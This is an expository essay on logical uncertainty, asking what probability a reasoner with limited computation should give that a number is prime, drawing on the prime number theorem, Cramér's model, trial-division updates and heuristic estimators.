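# What probability should a reasoner with limited computation give to "n is prime"?

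## Why a reasoner can be uncertain whether a number is prime

A person sees the number 510,511 and has ten seconds to bet on whether it is prime. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself; any other whole number greater than 1 is composite. The bet has a right answer, which she could find by long division in an afternoon. She would need to try only the 127 primes up to 714, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. In ten seconds she may notice that 510,511 is odd, that it does not end in 5, and that its digits sum to 13, which rules out 3 as a divisor. These checks don't settle whether the number is prime, so she has to bet while still uncertain.

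What she should pay depends on her credence, the probability she assigns to a statement. If her credence in "510,511 is prime" is 0.1, a ticket that pays $10 if the number is prime is worth $1 to her. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that most people would give each of the ten possible values of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random and nobody has the computing power to find it. For a large number N that nobody has yet tried to divide, Yuan suggests a credence of about 1/ln N that N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Yuan calls this state of mind logical uncertainty, while MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, prefers "deductive uncertainty". The usual rules of probability seem not to allow it.

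### Logical omniscience

In Yuan's version of the rules, a trivially true statement has probability 1, logically equivalent statements have the same probability, and the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". If we take the axioms of arithmetic as certain, any statement that follows from them is equivalent to a trivial truth, so by the second rule its probability is also 1. Completed trial division proves either that a number is prime or that it isn't, so the rules require the credence in "510,511 is prime" to be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience.

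A man wants to arrange N pennies in a full rectangle with at least two rows and two columns, which he can do only if N is composite. Before counting, he thinks N is between 50 and 59 inclusive, with each value equally likely. Two of the ten values, 53 and 59, are prime, so his credence that N is prime is 0.2. He pairs the pennies off and has one left over, so N is odd. Two of the five remaining values are prime, and his credence rises to 0.4. He then deals the pennies out in threes and again has some left over, which leaves 53, 55 and 59 and raises his credence to about 0.67. So far, the rules of probability have handled his uncertainty very well.

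Then he counts the pennies and gets 53. Under the rules, whatever follows from a statement is at least as probable as the statement itself, and "N is prime" follows from "N = 53" together with arithmetic. If he is sure of his count, his credence in "N is prime" must therefore rise to 1, even if he has never tried dividing 53 by 7. If he had counted first, the pairing and the dealing would not have changed his probabilities. Given N = 53, the probability that N is odd is already 1, and learning something that already had probability 1 changes no other probability. The rules allow uncertainty about how many pennies he has but not about the properties of a particular number, which is the only kind of uncertainty the person looking at 510,511 has.

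*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) discusses the two main arguments for keeping the rules. For the Dutch book argument, suppose the man with the pennies has a credence of 0.4 in "53 is composite". He should then be willing to pay $3.90 for a ticket that pays $10 if 53 is composite. He loses the $3.90 in every possible world, because 53 is prime in all of them. The accuracy argument reaches the same conclusion without bets. A credence of 0 in that statement is closer to the truth than 0.4 in every possible world, so a credence of 0.4 is needlessly inaccurate.

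Some philosophers accept the conclusion and treat omniscience as an ideal that people fall short of. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci, 2018) discusses David Christensen's defence of this view, which points out that everyone understands what ideal chess would be even though nobody plays it. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to make a move, whereas a believer may simply form no opinion. That reply does not help the person with ten seconds, who has to answer. She is better served by his argument that "calculate faster" is not a norm of rationality, so a perfectly rational thinker need not be fast and a rational attitude need not be accurate. If he is right, a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a mathematical statement can be faultless, and a weaker set of rules has to replace the usual ones.

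### Hacking's repair and Gaifman's

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, Hacking (2012) addresses a worry of the statistician Leonard Savage. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, someone who had to bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking's remedy, as Dogramaci reports it, is to make the rules depend on what the reasoner knows. She must be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one, and she must add the probabilities of two statements only once she knows that they cannot both be true.

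Pettigrew develops this idea using possible worlds. Both arguments for omniscience compare outcomes across a set of worlds and assume that every world in the set is logically possible. Pettigrew, following Hacking, instead uses the personally possible worlds, which are those the reasoner has not yet ruled out by looking, remembering or calculating. A credence is then irrational only if some alternative does better in all of those worlds. The permitted credences are exactly the weighted averages of the patterns of true (1) and false (0) that the reasoner has not excluded.

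Suppose a reasoner has credences in two statements, P for "510,511 is prime" and D for "7 divides 510,511". If she has not thought about how they are connected, she treats all four combinations of true and false as possible, and she may have any pair of credences, including 0.9 in both. Once she recalls that no prime larger than 7 is a multiple of 7, she rules out the combination in which both are true, and her two credences may no longer sum to more than 1. She then divides 510,511 by 7 and finds a remainder of 1, so D is false. She updates by the ordinary rule, which here means dividing her credence in P by one minus her old credence in D. If she started with 0.08 in P and 1/7 in D, she now has about 0.093 in P. The division has given her partial evidence that 510,511 is prime.

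But if she had started with 0.5 in P, she would have ended with about 0.58, also without breaking any rule. The repair constrains how credences fit together and how they change, but it barely constrains where they start. Pettigrew gives a more extreme example with three statements, A, B and a third that is in fact "A or B". For someone who has not noticed this, every assignment of credences to the three is rational, even one that gives "A or B" a lower credence than A.

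Dogramaci thinks that norms of this kind are empty, because any proposition might be false in some world that some person has not ruled out. Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. There may be no proposition that everyone must be certain of, but each person must still be certain of what she has worked out herself. This seems a fair answer to the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't help the bettor, who has worked out very little.

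A second worry is that the repair excuses laziness, because someone who never calculates never rules anything out. Pettigrew responds with a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, by which a reasoner ought to acquire information whenever it would improve her decisions by more than it costs. Suppose she wins $10 for correctly calling 510,511 prime or composite. With a credence of 0.08 in "prime", she calls "composite" and expects to win $9.20. Knowing the answer would raise that to $10, so she should work it out only if the work costs her less than 80 cents. An agent for whom calculation is free should always calculate, so Pettigrew recovers omniscience only for ideal agents. But if the reasoner's credence were 0.5, knowing the answer would be worth $5 to her, so how much she should spend on calculating depends on her credence, which the theory leaves open.

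Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) limits the sentences instead of the worlds. A reasoner handles only a limited stock of sentences, and Gaifman requires her credences to be coherent over that stock alone. A proof constrains her credences only if she can carry it out with sentences from the stock. The bettor's stock might include "510,511 is odd" and "3 divides 510,511". It probably does not include the true sentence "510,511 = 19 × 26,869", which would force her credence in "510,511 is prime" down to 0. Gaifman gives the example of Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century scholar who wrongly took 2⁶⁷ − 1 for a prime. The mistake did not damage his other beliefs, because so few known deductions linked that number to the rest of arithmetic.

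Unlike Hacking's version, Gaifman's requires the credences in "510,511 is prime" and its negation to sum to 1 from the start if both sentences are in the stock, even if the bettor hasn't reflected on it. But this requirement allows credences of 0.08 and 0.92 as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The theory also doesn't specify which sentences belong in the stock, and Pettigrew considers it an advantage of his own account that it needs no such restricted language.

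So neither repair determines a single probability. MacFie, who models fair bets on unproven statements, accepts that some of this indeterminacy will remain. If mathematicians ever published proofs that made a theorem only probable, the probabilities would be partly subjective. Still, 0.5 seems a worse probability than 0.08 to give to a six-digit number being prime, and the reason has to do with how often such numbers are prime. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses facts of this kind through an algorithm that learns patterns of truth among statements before it can evaluate them. A simpler way to use them is to score the reasoner's probabilities against the correct answers.

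### Keeping score

A reasoner is calibrated when her credences match the frequencies. If the bettor gives a credence of 0.1 to each of 200 numbers and 20 of them are prime, she is calibrated at 0.1, but if 60 of them are prime, she is not.

A scoring rule instead penalizes each credence separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Since 510,511 is composite, a credence of 0.1 that it is prime receives a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01. If it had been prime, the penalty would have been 0.9² = 0.81. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reasoner gave to the actual outcome. For the same credence, the log score is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and it would have been −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, if the number had been prime. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the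 Brier score does, and its penalty for a credence of 0 in a truth is infinite.

Both scores are proper, meaning that a reasoner minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence. Under the Brier score, if her credence is p and she reports x, her expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x². Its derivative with respect to x is 2(x − p), so the minimum is at x = p.

However, a score on a single number cannot show what her credence should have been. Since 510,511 is divisible by 19, the best possible credence that it is prime is 0, and her score measures only how far she was from 0. Suppose she said 0.02 because she disliked the look of the digits. She would score better than someone who said 0.08 because about 8 per cent of six-digit numbers are prime, but only by luck. The target credence is the one that a reasoner with her information and her ten seconds *ought* to have. It is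 distinct from both the true answer, "composite", and the credence she happens to have, 0.02.

Averaging the Brier score over many numbers gives an objection to 0.5 that neither Hacking's theory nor Gaifman's could provide. Suppose a share f of some set of numbers is prime, and the reasoner gives every number in the set the same credence x. Her average score is f(1 − x)² + (1 − f)x², which is the earlier expression with f in place of p, so her best choice is x = f. Of the 900,000 six-digit numbers, 68,906 are prime, so f is about 0.077. Giving each of them a credence of 0.077 results in an average score of 0.071, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 (lower is better).

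Giving 510,511 a probability of 0.077 depends on choosing the six-digit numbers as the reference class, the set whose frequency is used. Any number belongs to many such sets, with different frequencies of primes, and statisticians and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. For example, 510,511 is also an odd six-digit number, and about 15.3 per cent of those are prime. Someone who gives 0 for even six-digit numbers and 0.153 for odd ones is just as well calibrated as someone who gives 0.077 for all of them, so calibration alone is not enough to choose between the two, though the first has a better average Brier score, 0.065. 510,511 is also one more than 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, the product of the first seven primes. There are six smaller numbers of this form (3, 7, 31, 211, 2,311 and 30,031), and all but the last are prime. A reasoner who noticed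 this might be tempted to go as high as 5/6, but that frequency comes from only six numbers, all much smaller than 510,511.

For ordinary events, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. An insurer who follows this advice stops narrowing the class when the records run out. Arithmetic has no such limit, because anyone can work out the frequency of primes in any finite class of numbers by testing each member. Followed to the end, the advice leads to the class that contains only 510,511, where the frequency of primes is 0, so following it again requires omniscience. The bettor stops earlier only because she has ten seconds, and someone with a pocket calculator could narrow the class further in the same time.

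## A number known only by its size

Suppose the number is in a sealed envelope, and the bettor knows only that it is close to 10²⁰. She cannot look at its last digit or add up its digits, so her only reference class is the numbers of about that size. To set her credence, she needs to know what share of them are prime.

### How common primes are near n

Carl Friedrich Gauss found the answer by counting primes. In an 1849 letter quoted in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes* (Brent, 2014), he recalled working out as a boy that the density of primes around x is about 1/ln x. *The distribution of prime numbers* (Soundararajan, 2006) describes how he split the numbers up to three million into blocks of 100 and tabulated how many blocks held no primes, how many held one, and so on. Jacques Hadamard and Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved Gauss's estimate in 1896, in the form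 of the prime number theorem. It states that the ratio of π(x), the number of primes up to x, to x/ln x tends to 1 as x grows.

The theorem gives the number of primes up to x, but the bettor needs the share of primes near n. Between x and 1.01x there are π(1.01x) − π(x) primes, which is roughly 1.01x/ln(1.01x) − x/ln x. Since ln(1.01x) is only about 0.01 more than ln x, the two logarithms are nearly equal when x is large, and the difference is about 0.01x/ln x. The interval contains about 0.01x numbers, so about 1 in ln x of them is prime, and the prime density near n is about 1/ln n. Any other fixed percentage would give the same result as 1 per cent.

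The density of primes near n is lower than the average share of primes up to n. Of the numbers below one million, 78,498 are prime, or 7.85 per cent, but the density at one million is 1/13.82, or 7.24 per cent. The average is higher because it includes the small numbers, where primes are more common (25 of the first 100 numbers are prime). Primes continue to thin out above one million, and the second million contains 70,435 of them, or 7.04 per cent. So a bettor who knows only that n is at most a million should say 7.85 per cent, and one who knows that n is close to a million should say 7.24 per cent.

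For larger numbers the distinction matters less. Near 10²⁰ the density is 1/46.05, or 2.17 per cent, and the average share up to 10²⁰ is 2.22 per cent. The bettor also doesn't need to define "close to" precisely, because the density falls only from 2.29 per cent at 10¹⁹ to 2.07 per cent at 10²¹. The choice of reference class, which was troublesome for 510,511, therefore hardly affects her answer here.

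The class has to be fairly wide, though. Martin Huxley and Roger Heath-Brown proved that the share of primes approaches 1/ln x in every stretch of length x^(7/12), as Brent reports. At 10²⁰ that is about 460 billion numbers. Stretches slightly longer than √x are enough if the Riemann hypothesis is true, an unproved conjecture that implies tight limits on how far prime counts can stray. Much shorter ones can be very unrepresentative. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) mentions the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, which is followed by 1,131 composite numbers in a row. At a density of 1/ln x, about 32 of them would be prime.

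### The number was not drawn at random

The case for 1/ln n as the target is that about this fraction of the numbers near n are prime. If the bettor opens many envelopes containing numbers near 10²⁰, filled without regard to which numbers are prime, about 2.17 per cent of the numbers will be prime. A credence of 0.0217 that each is prime is therefore calibrated, and no other single credence has a lower expected Brier or log score over numbers of that size.

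The obvious objection is that n is a particular number, either prime or composite, and nobody drew it at random. *Goldbach a curious conjecture*, a 2019 post on a blog about the theory of computation, calls it "silly" to think of the primes as random, since they are a fixed sequence, but defends the habit as a source of good guesses. Banks and colleagues quote G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, who wrote in 1923 that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

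Hardy and Littlewood had a specific reason for distrusting probability here. Suppose we treat "2 does not divide n", "3 does not divide n" and so on as independent events, with chances 1/2, 2/3 and, for a general prime p, 1 − 1/p. Only primes up to √n need checking, so we multiply the chances for those. Ekedahl's *Prime number heuristics* shows that the product is about 1.12/ln n, which is 12 per cent too high. We could just as well multiply over all primes below n, which would halve the product. Probability alone gives us no reason to choose one stopping point over the other. But this is an objection to one way of deriving the density, and the bettor doesn't need that derivation because her 2.17 per cent comes from a theorem about how many primes there are.

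She still needs a reason to apply that share to the number in her envelope. One reply is that she can treat n as if it had been drawn at random, because she can't tell it from its neighbours. Suppose she knows that K of the m numbers around 10²⁰ are prime but not which ones. Then exactly K of the m statements "this one is prime" are true in every possibility she hasn't ruled out. On Pettigrew's account, her credences must be a weighted average of those possibilities, so they must add up to K. If she has no reason to favour any of the m numbers, she gives each the same credence, K/m, which is about 1/ln n. This argument supplies the starting point that Hacking's and Gaifman's rules left open.

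However, coherence alone does not require her to treat the m numbers alike. That is an extra premise, and it can fail. If she opens the envelope, she can see whether the number is even, so the m numbers no longer look alike to her. The premise can also fail while the envelope is sealed, if she knows something about the person who filled it. Someone setting a quiz on primes might well choose a prime half the time to keep it interesting. If she knows the setter does this, her credence should be about 0.5, however large the number is.

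The objection is partly right, because how n was chosen matters. Size alone gives 1/ln n only if, as far as the bettor knows, the choice had nothing to do with whether n is prime. This condition concerns her information and doesn't require an actual lottery. If the quiz-setter favours primes and she doesn't know it, her credence should still be 0.0217. She will be badly calibrated over the evening, and she should change her credence once she notices.

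### Cramér's coins

Betting on two numbers at once is harder. In the 1930s, the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed a model that gives a probability for any combination of numbers. The model labels each n from 3 upwards "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Mathematicians work out which properties the resulting random set has with probability 1, and conjecture that the real primes have them too.

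This works very well for some purposes. Granville and Lumley (2020), in *Primes in short intervals*, give the total count as an example. The difference between the number of heads up to N and its expected value grows only slightly faster than √N, and the corresponding statement about the real primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

The bettor could use the coins' probabilities as her credences. She would then correctly give 1/ln n to each number, and she would multiply these credences when betting that two numbers are both prime. Near 10²⁰, she would give a credence of (1/ln n)², or 4.7 in 10,000, to n and n + 1 both being prime, and the same to n and n + 2. But one of n and n + 1 is always even, so for numbers of this size her credence that both are prime should be 0.

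For n and n + 2, assuming independence makes the estimate too low instead of too high. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, shows how to correct it one small prime at a time. If n is odd, so is n + 2, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2. Independence would make it 1/4, so the correction for the prime 2 doubles the estimate. For 3, neither number is divisible only if n leaves a remainder of 2, which has a chance of 1/3. Independence would make it 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. The combined correction is 1.37 after these four primes and converges to 1.3203 over all primes.

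The corrected credence is therefore about 1.32/(ln n)², or 6.2 in 10,000 near 10²⁰. Hardy and Littlewood had conjectured the same formula by a different route. It agrees well with counts of actual pairs. There are 8,169 pairs of primes two apart below one million, and adding up the formula over that range gives about 8,250, while independent coins give only about 6,250. The formula remains unproved, and *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) still refers to it as a conjecture. Pintz notes that mathematicians generally believe the uncorrected estimate is wrong but cannot disprove even that.

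### Runs of numbers

Mathematicians knew about the problem with pairs from the start, but according to Pintz they generally believed until 1985 that the coins gave reliable counts of primes in longer runs. Take the numbers from x to x + (ln x)^λ, where λ is a fixed power greater than 2. The expected number of heads is about (ln x)^(λ−1), and with probability 1 the ratio of the actual number to the expected one tends to 1 as x grows. Helmut Maier proved that this is not true of the primes. For any λ, however large x gets, some runs have too many primes by at least a fixed percentage, and others have too few. Brent relays a recollection that the number theorists Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg were both astonished by the result.

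Maier looked at runs that begin just after a number x divisible by every prime up to some bound z. In such a run, x + k is divisible by the same primes up to z as k is. The only values of k up to z² divisible by none of these primes are 1 and the primes between z and z², and there are about 0.50z²/ln z of them when z is large. A typical run of the same length has about 0.56z²/ln z numbers divisible by none of these primes. Maier's runs therefore have about 11 per cent fewer candidates for primes and, on average over such starting points, 11 per cent fewer primes. Since x is a multiple of every prime up to z, z can be at most about ln x, so the effect appears in runs whose length is a power of ln x. In Granville and Lumley's account, the known shortfall for λ just above 2 is this 11 per cent, and the known surplus is about 1.5 per cent. Both shrink towards zero as λ increases.

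The 2.17 per cent still holds for a number in a sealed envelope. Selberg had shown, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all runs much longer than (ln x)² contain about the expected number of primes, so Maier's exceptions are rare. A bettor who knows only the size of n has no reason to think that n lies in one of them. If she learned that n comes shortly after a multiple of all the small primes, she would know something about its possible factors as well as its size. Granville likewise repaired the model by discarding every number with a small prime factor before tossing coins for the rest.

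She should give up the near-certainty about long runs that the coins would justify. In other respects the coins would make her too uncertain. Brent took ten million numbers starting at 10¹⁰, divided them into 1,000 bins of 10,000, and compared the number of primes in each bin with the roughly 434 that the density gives. The counts were so even that independent coins would have less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of matching the expected numbers as closely. Montgomery and Soundararajan, in a paper also called *Primes in short intervals*, conjecture that the variance of the count is smaller than the coins imply. For runs of 10,000 numbers near 10¹⁰, their formula gives about 60 per cent of the variance that the coins would.

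Granville's repair does not fully solve this problem. Pintz considered models that first discard some composites and then choose independently at random whether to count each remaining number as prime. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, no such model can reproduce how regular the primes are over very long ranges unless nearly all the remaining numbers are already prime.

### Credences in pairs

None of this would show up in a score on single numbers. Two bettors who both give 0.0217 to every number near 10²⁰ will have identical average Brier scores, even if one treats each number as an independent, weighted coin flip and the other knows the prime number theorem and the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. But the first will pay up to $4.72 for a ticket that pays $10,000 if n and n + 1 are both prime, while the second knows that the ticket is worthless. For a ticket on n and n + 2, the first will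 still pay only $4.72, and the second will pay up to $6.23.

The argument from indistinguishable neighbours does not favour the coins in general either. Suppose the bettor knows only that two sealed envelopes hold different numbers near 10²⁰. If K of the m numbers in that region are prime, and she treats every pair alike, her credence that both are prime is K(K − 1)/(m(m − 1)). That is almost exactly 1/(ln n)², so multiplying is correct here. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is consistent with this because, as Banks and colleagues explain, its correction factors average 1 over all the possible distances between two numbers. But no individual distance has a factor of 1, since the factor is 0 for every odd distance and at least 1.32 for every even one.

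Once the reasoner learns how far apart the two numbers are, she should stop multiplying their separate probabilities of being prime, even though she has learned nothing new about either number on its own. Her reference class becomes the pairs of numbers that distance apart. The prime number theorem gives her the frequency she needs for a single number, but for pairs an even distance apart she has to rely on a conjecture.

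## A number checked for small factors

Once the bettor opens an envelope and reads the number, she knows more about it than its size. Suppose the number is 442,537. In an online discussion of probability in mathematics, one contributor began with a credence of about 18 per cent that this number is prime, then doubled it to about 35 per cent because the number is odd. The doubling was right, but the starting point was too high because the contributor had used base-10 logarithms. The natural logarithm of 442,537 is almost exactly 13, so the density of primes near it is 1/13, or 7.7 per cent, and learning that the number is odd raises the credence to 15.4 per cent.

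### Conditioning on a few facts

The contributor was commenting on a proposal for avoiding logical omniscience, in which a reasoner conditions on a few consequences of the axioms of arithmetic but not on the axioms themselves. She treats "prime" as a label with no definition and assumes that about 1 in ln n of the numbers near n carry it, that every number carrying it is odd (which is true of every prime except 2), and that half of all numbers are odd. Many assignments of probability fit these assumptions, and she picks the one with the greatest entropy, which adds the least information to them.

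When she sees that 442,537 is odd, she uses Bayes' theorem to update her credence. She multiplies her old credence by the probability that a prime is odd, which is 1, and divides by the probability that any number is odd, which is 1/2, to get 0.077 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.154. Her credence can stay between 0 and 1 because none of her assumptions connects the label with division.

In the proposal's example, two robots compete in a timed game to pick out the primes from a set of large numbers. One robot knows the axioms and has to test each number completely before it can give a probability, so it runs out of time. The other knows only a few well-chosen facts, so it answers quickly and wins.

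But the proposal doesn't specify which facts the reasoner should use. She could include the fact that five of the first six numbers of the same form as 510,511 are prime, and end up with a credence of 5/6 that 510,511 is prime, when it is composite. She also still has to reason perfectly with "and", "or" and "not", and nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether a long combination of such statements can be true. The contributor who supplied 442,537 suggested what seems a better description, in which the reasoner starts from 1/ln n and updates only on the results of calculations she has carried out.

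Some of these calculations take almost no effort. A person who reads 442,537 in decimal sees that it ends in 7, which rules out 2 and 5 as factors. That alone raises her credence to 19.2 per cent. So 7.7 per cent, which is right for a number in a sealed envelope, is hardly ever right for one she can see.

### One prime at a time

The rule for oddness works for any prime p. If p does not divide n, n has passed a check that every prime larger than p passes but only a fraction 1 − 1/p of all numbers pass. By Bayes' theorem, the reasoner divides her credence by 1 − 1/p, which multiplies it by p/(p − 1). The multiplier is 2 for the prime 2, 3/2 for 3 and 5/4 for 5. The digits of 442,537 sum to 25, so 3 does not divide it, and her credence after the checks for 2, 3 and 5 is 7.7 per cent × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 28.8 per cent.

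Multiplying in this way assumes that the checks are independent. For small primes they are exactly independent. Any 30 consecutive whole numbers include 8 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 8/30 equals 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5. With the primes up to 13, the pattern of numbers that pass every check repeats every 30,030 numbers, so there are 14 complete cycles below 442,537. With the primes up to 29, the pattern repeats only after about 6.5 billion numbers, so the product is a very good approximation rather than an exact value.

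None of the primes up to 29 divides 442,537. Her credence rises to 34 per cent after she tries 7, 40 per cent after 13 and 49 per cent after 29. Trying 31 takes it just past 50 per cent, so if she has to call the number prime or composite, she should switch to "prime" at that point. After she has tried all 25 primes below 100, the product gives 64 per cent, which is about one percentage point too high for a reason explained below.

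At every stage, the reasoner is trying to estimate the conditional density, which is the share of primes among the numbers near n that gave the same results on the same checks. Anyone could estimate this share by sampling. If she tested 100 numbers near 442,537 that have no prime factor up to 29, she would find about 49 primes, give or take 5.

To settle the question, she has to try every prime up to the square root of 442,537, which is about 665. None of these 121 primes divides 442,537, so it is prime.

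The checks lower her average Brier score over many numbers, though the single result that this number is prime does not show that 64 per cent was a better credence than 7.7 per cent. Let d be the prime density near n and c the credence that she gives to numbers that pass all her checks. She gives 0 to the numbers that fail, so their Brier score is 0. The numbers that pass make up a share d/c of the total and have an average score of c(1 − c), so her average over all the numbers is d(1 − c). Near 442,537 this is 0.071 if she makes no checks, 0.055 if she tries 2, 3 and 5, and 0.039 if she tries every prime up to 29. It reaches 0 only when c is 1, after complete trial division.

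### Where multiplication stops working

There is a shortcut for long lists of checks. In 1874 Franz Mertens proved that the product of p/(p − 1) over all primes up to y is close to e^γ ln y when y is large, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and e^γ is about 1.781. So after clearing all the primes up to y, a reasoner who keeps multiplying has a credence of about

1.781 × ln y / ln n.

For y = 100 and n = 442,537, the formula gives 63.1 per cent. When y reaches √n, trial division is complete and a number with no factor found is certainly prime, but the formula gives only 1.781/2, or 89 per cent, for every n, because ln √n is half of ln n. The same mismatch makes the product of the chances 1 − 1/p over primes up to √n about 12 per cent larger than the true density of primes.

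The multiplication rule treats divisibility by different primes as independent, which is inaccurate for large primes. Suppose a reasoner has ruled out every prime factor below 500 and is about to try 503. The rule assumes that 1 in 503 of the remaining candidates is a multiple of 503. A multiple of 503 near 442,537 is 503 times a number near 880, and it remains a candidate only if that smaller number also has no prime factor below 500, which means the smaller number is prime. About 1 in 6.8 of the numbers near 880 are prime, but only about 1 in 12 of all numbers near 442,537 are still candidates. Multiples of 503 therefore make up about 1 in 285 of the candidates, more than the rule assumes, so finding that 503 does not divide the number is stronger evidence that it is prime than the rule implies.

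In 1937 Alexander Buchstab found the function that corrects the rule. Write y as n^(1/u), so that u is ln n divided by ln y. The share of numbers near n that have no prime factor up to y is about ω(u)/ln y, where ω is Buchstab's function. Dividing the prime density 1/ln n by this share gives a conditional density of

1/(u ω(u)).

When u is large, meaning that she has tried only small primes, ω(u) is very close to 1/1.781 and the correction makes no difference. For u between 2 and 3, u ω(u) equals 1 + ln(u − 1), so the conditional density is

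1/(1 + ln(u − 1)).

This follows from counting the composites that remain. If u is at most 3, every surviving composite near n has exactly two prime factors, because three factors larger than the cube root of n would multiply to more than n. For each prime p between y and √n, about 1 in p numbers are multiples of p, and about 1 in ln(n/p) of those are p times another prime. Summing over these p gives about ln(u − 1) surviving composites for every prime. At u = 2 there are none, so the conditional density is 1.

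For 442,537, the two formulas give these credences, in per cent:

| Primes cleared | 1.781 × ln y / ln n | 1/(u ω(u)) |
|---|---|---|
| below 100 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| below 200 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| below 300 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| below 400 | 82.1 | 86.4 |
| below 500 | 85.1 | 91.9 |
| up to √n | 89.1 | 100 |

Both are approximations that improve as n grows. At y = 100, summing the surviving composites over the actual primes from 101 to 661 gives 0.59 composites per prime, so the conditional density is about 63 per cent. The correction is noticeable only to a reasoner who has done a large part of the checking, so one who stops at 100 can ignore it.

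### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often multiply the probabilities of events when they see no connection between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn this habit into a general method. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B and know nothing about how the two are related, we presume they are independent and multiply the estimates. If we later notice a relation, we revise the result. The bettor presumes independence when she treats divisibility by 17 and by 19 as unrelated, and the extra multiples of 503 are the kind of relation that should make her revise.

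This is delicate, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The paper treats divisibility by each prime below x as independent and solves the resulting equation for the unknown prime density, which gives 1/ln x. But by Mertens' theorem, the same product over the actual primes below x is about 0.56/ln x, little more than half the true density.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. A bettor who gives 49 per cent to each of many numbers that have passed the same checks expects about half of them to be composite. The second is defeasibility, the possibility that she will notice something that changes the estimate completely, which her 49 per cent does not take into account. For example, 435,599 has no prime factor below 500, and by the corrected formula a reasoner who has checked this should give it a credence of 92 per cent.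 But 435,599 is one less than 660², so it equals 659 × 661, and a reasoner who notices this will lower her credence to 0.

The paper's most dramatic case is Fermat's last theorem, which states that aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ has no solution in positive whole numbers when k is greater than 2. For fourth powers, treating events as independent gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. Accounting for one small case and several correlations then moves the estimate up and down between 1.4 and 2.8 per cent. For cubes, the same method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, with about three expected for a and b up to a million. There are none in that range, but this is only mild evidence of a mistake, since the method gave that outcome about a 5 per cent chance. However, an algebraic identity turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution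 must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

The aim is a program called a heuristic estimator, which takes a statement and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess. A proof verifier, by contrast, takes a statement and a supposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof. Given "442,537 is prime", the prime number theorem and the divisions done so far, a heuristic estimator should return the conditional density. Christiano, Neyman and Xu, who were all at the Alignment Research Center when they wrote the paper, hoped eventually to use such programs to estimate how often a neural network will fail in situations too rare to find by testing.

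"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" lists six properties that a good estimator should have, and reports that no estimator was known to have all six. For instance, the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates, estimates should be consistent with any proof the estimator has been given, and repeating or reordering the arguments should make no difference. The paper's own attempt tracks some correlations between quantities and sets the others to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, Y has a covariance of 0.9 with both X and Z, and nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. If the estimator sets that covariance to zero, its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, although a square is never negative. The known covariances force the missing one to be at least 0.6, so the lack of a calculation was a poor reason to set it to zero.

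*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, a follow-up by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Suppose the bettor has checked only that n is odd, and has a credence of 15.4 per cent. If she now divides by 3, there is a 1 in 3 chance that her credence will fall to 0 and a 2 in 3 chance that it will rise to 23.1 per cent. The average of these is 15.4 per cent. If the average were higher, she should raise her credence before doing the division. In the paper's notation, G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given the arguments Π, and for any smaller set of arguments Π′ contained in Π, the requirement is that

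G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The paper acknowledges difficulties with this requirement. A program could meet it trivially by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. The alternative is to require that the program's errors average zero over some distribution of problems, but this brings back the reference class problem, because somebody has to choose the distribution. This alternative is also as weak as calibration, since a flat 7.7 per cent for every number near 442,537 would meet it. To rule out the flat estimate, we have to require that errors also be uncorrelated with other things the reasoner can compute, such as whether the number is odd. Requirements of this kind can take a lot of computation to meet. For one problem, estimating the average product of correlated normal variables, Christiano and colleagues prove that finding an estimate of a simple linear form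 that meets them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a family of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

### Checks made and checks available

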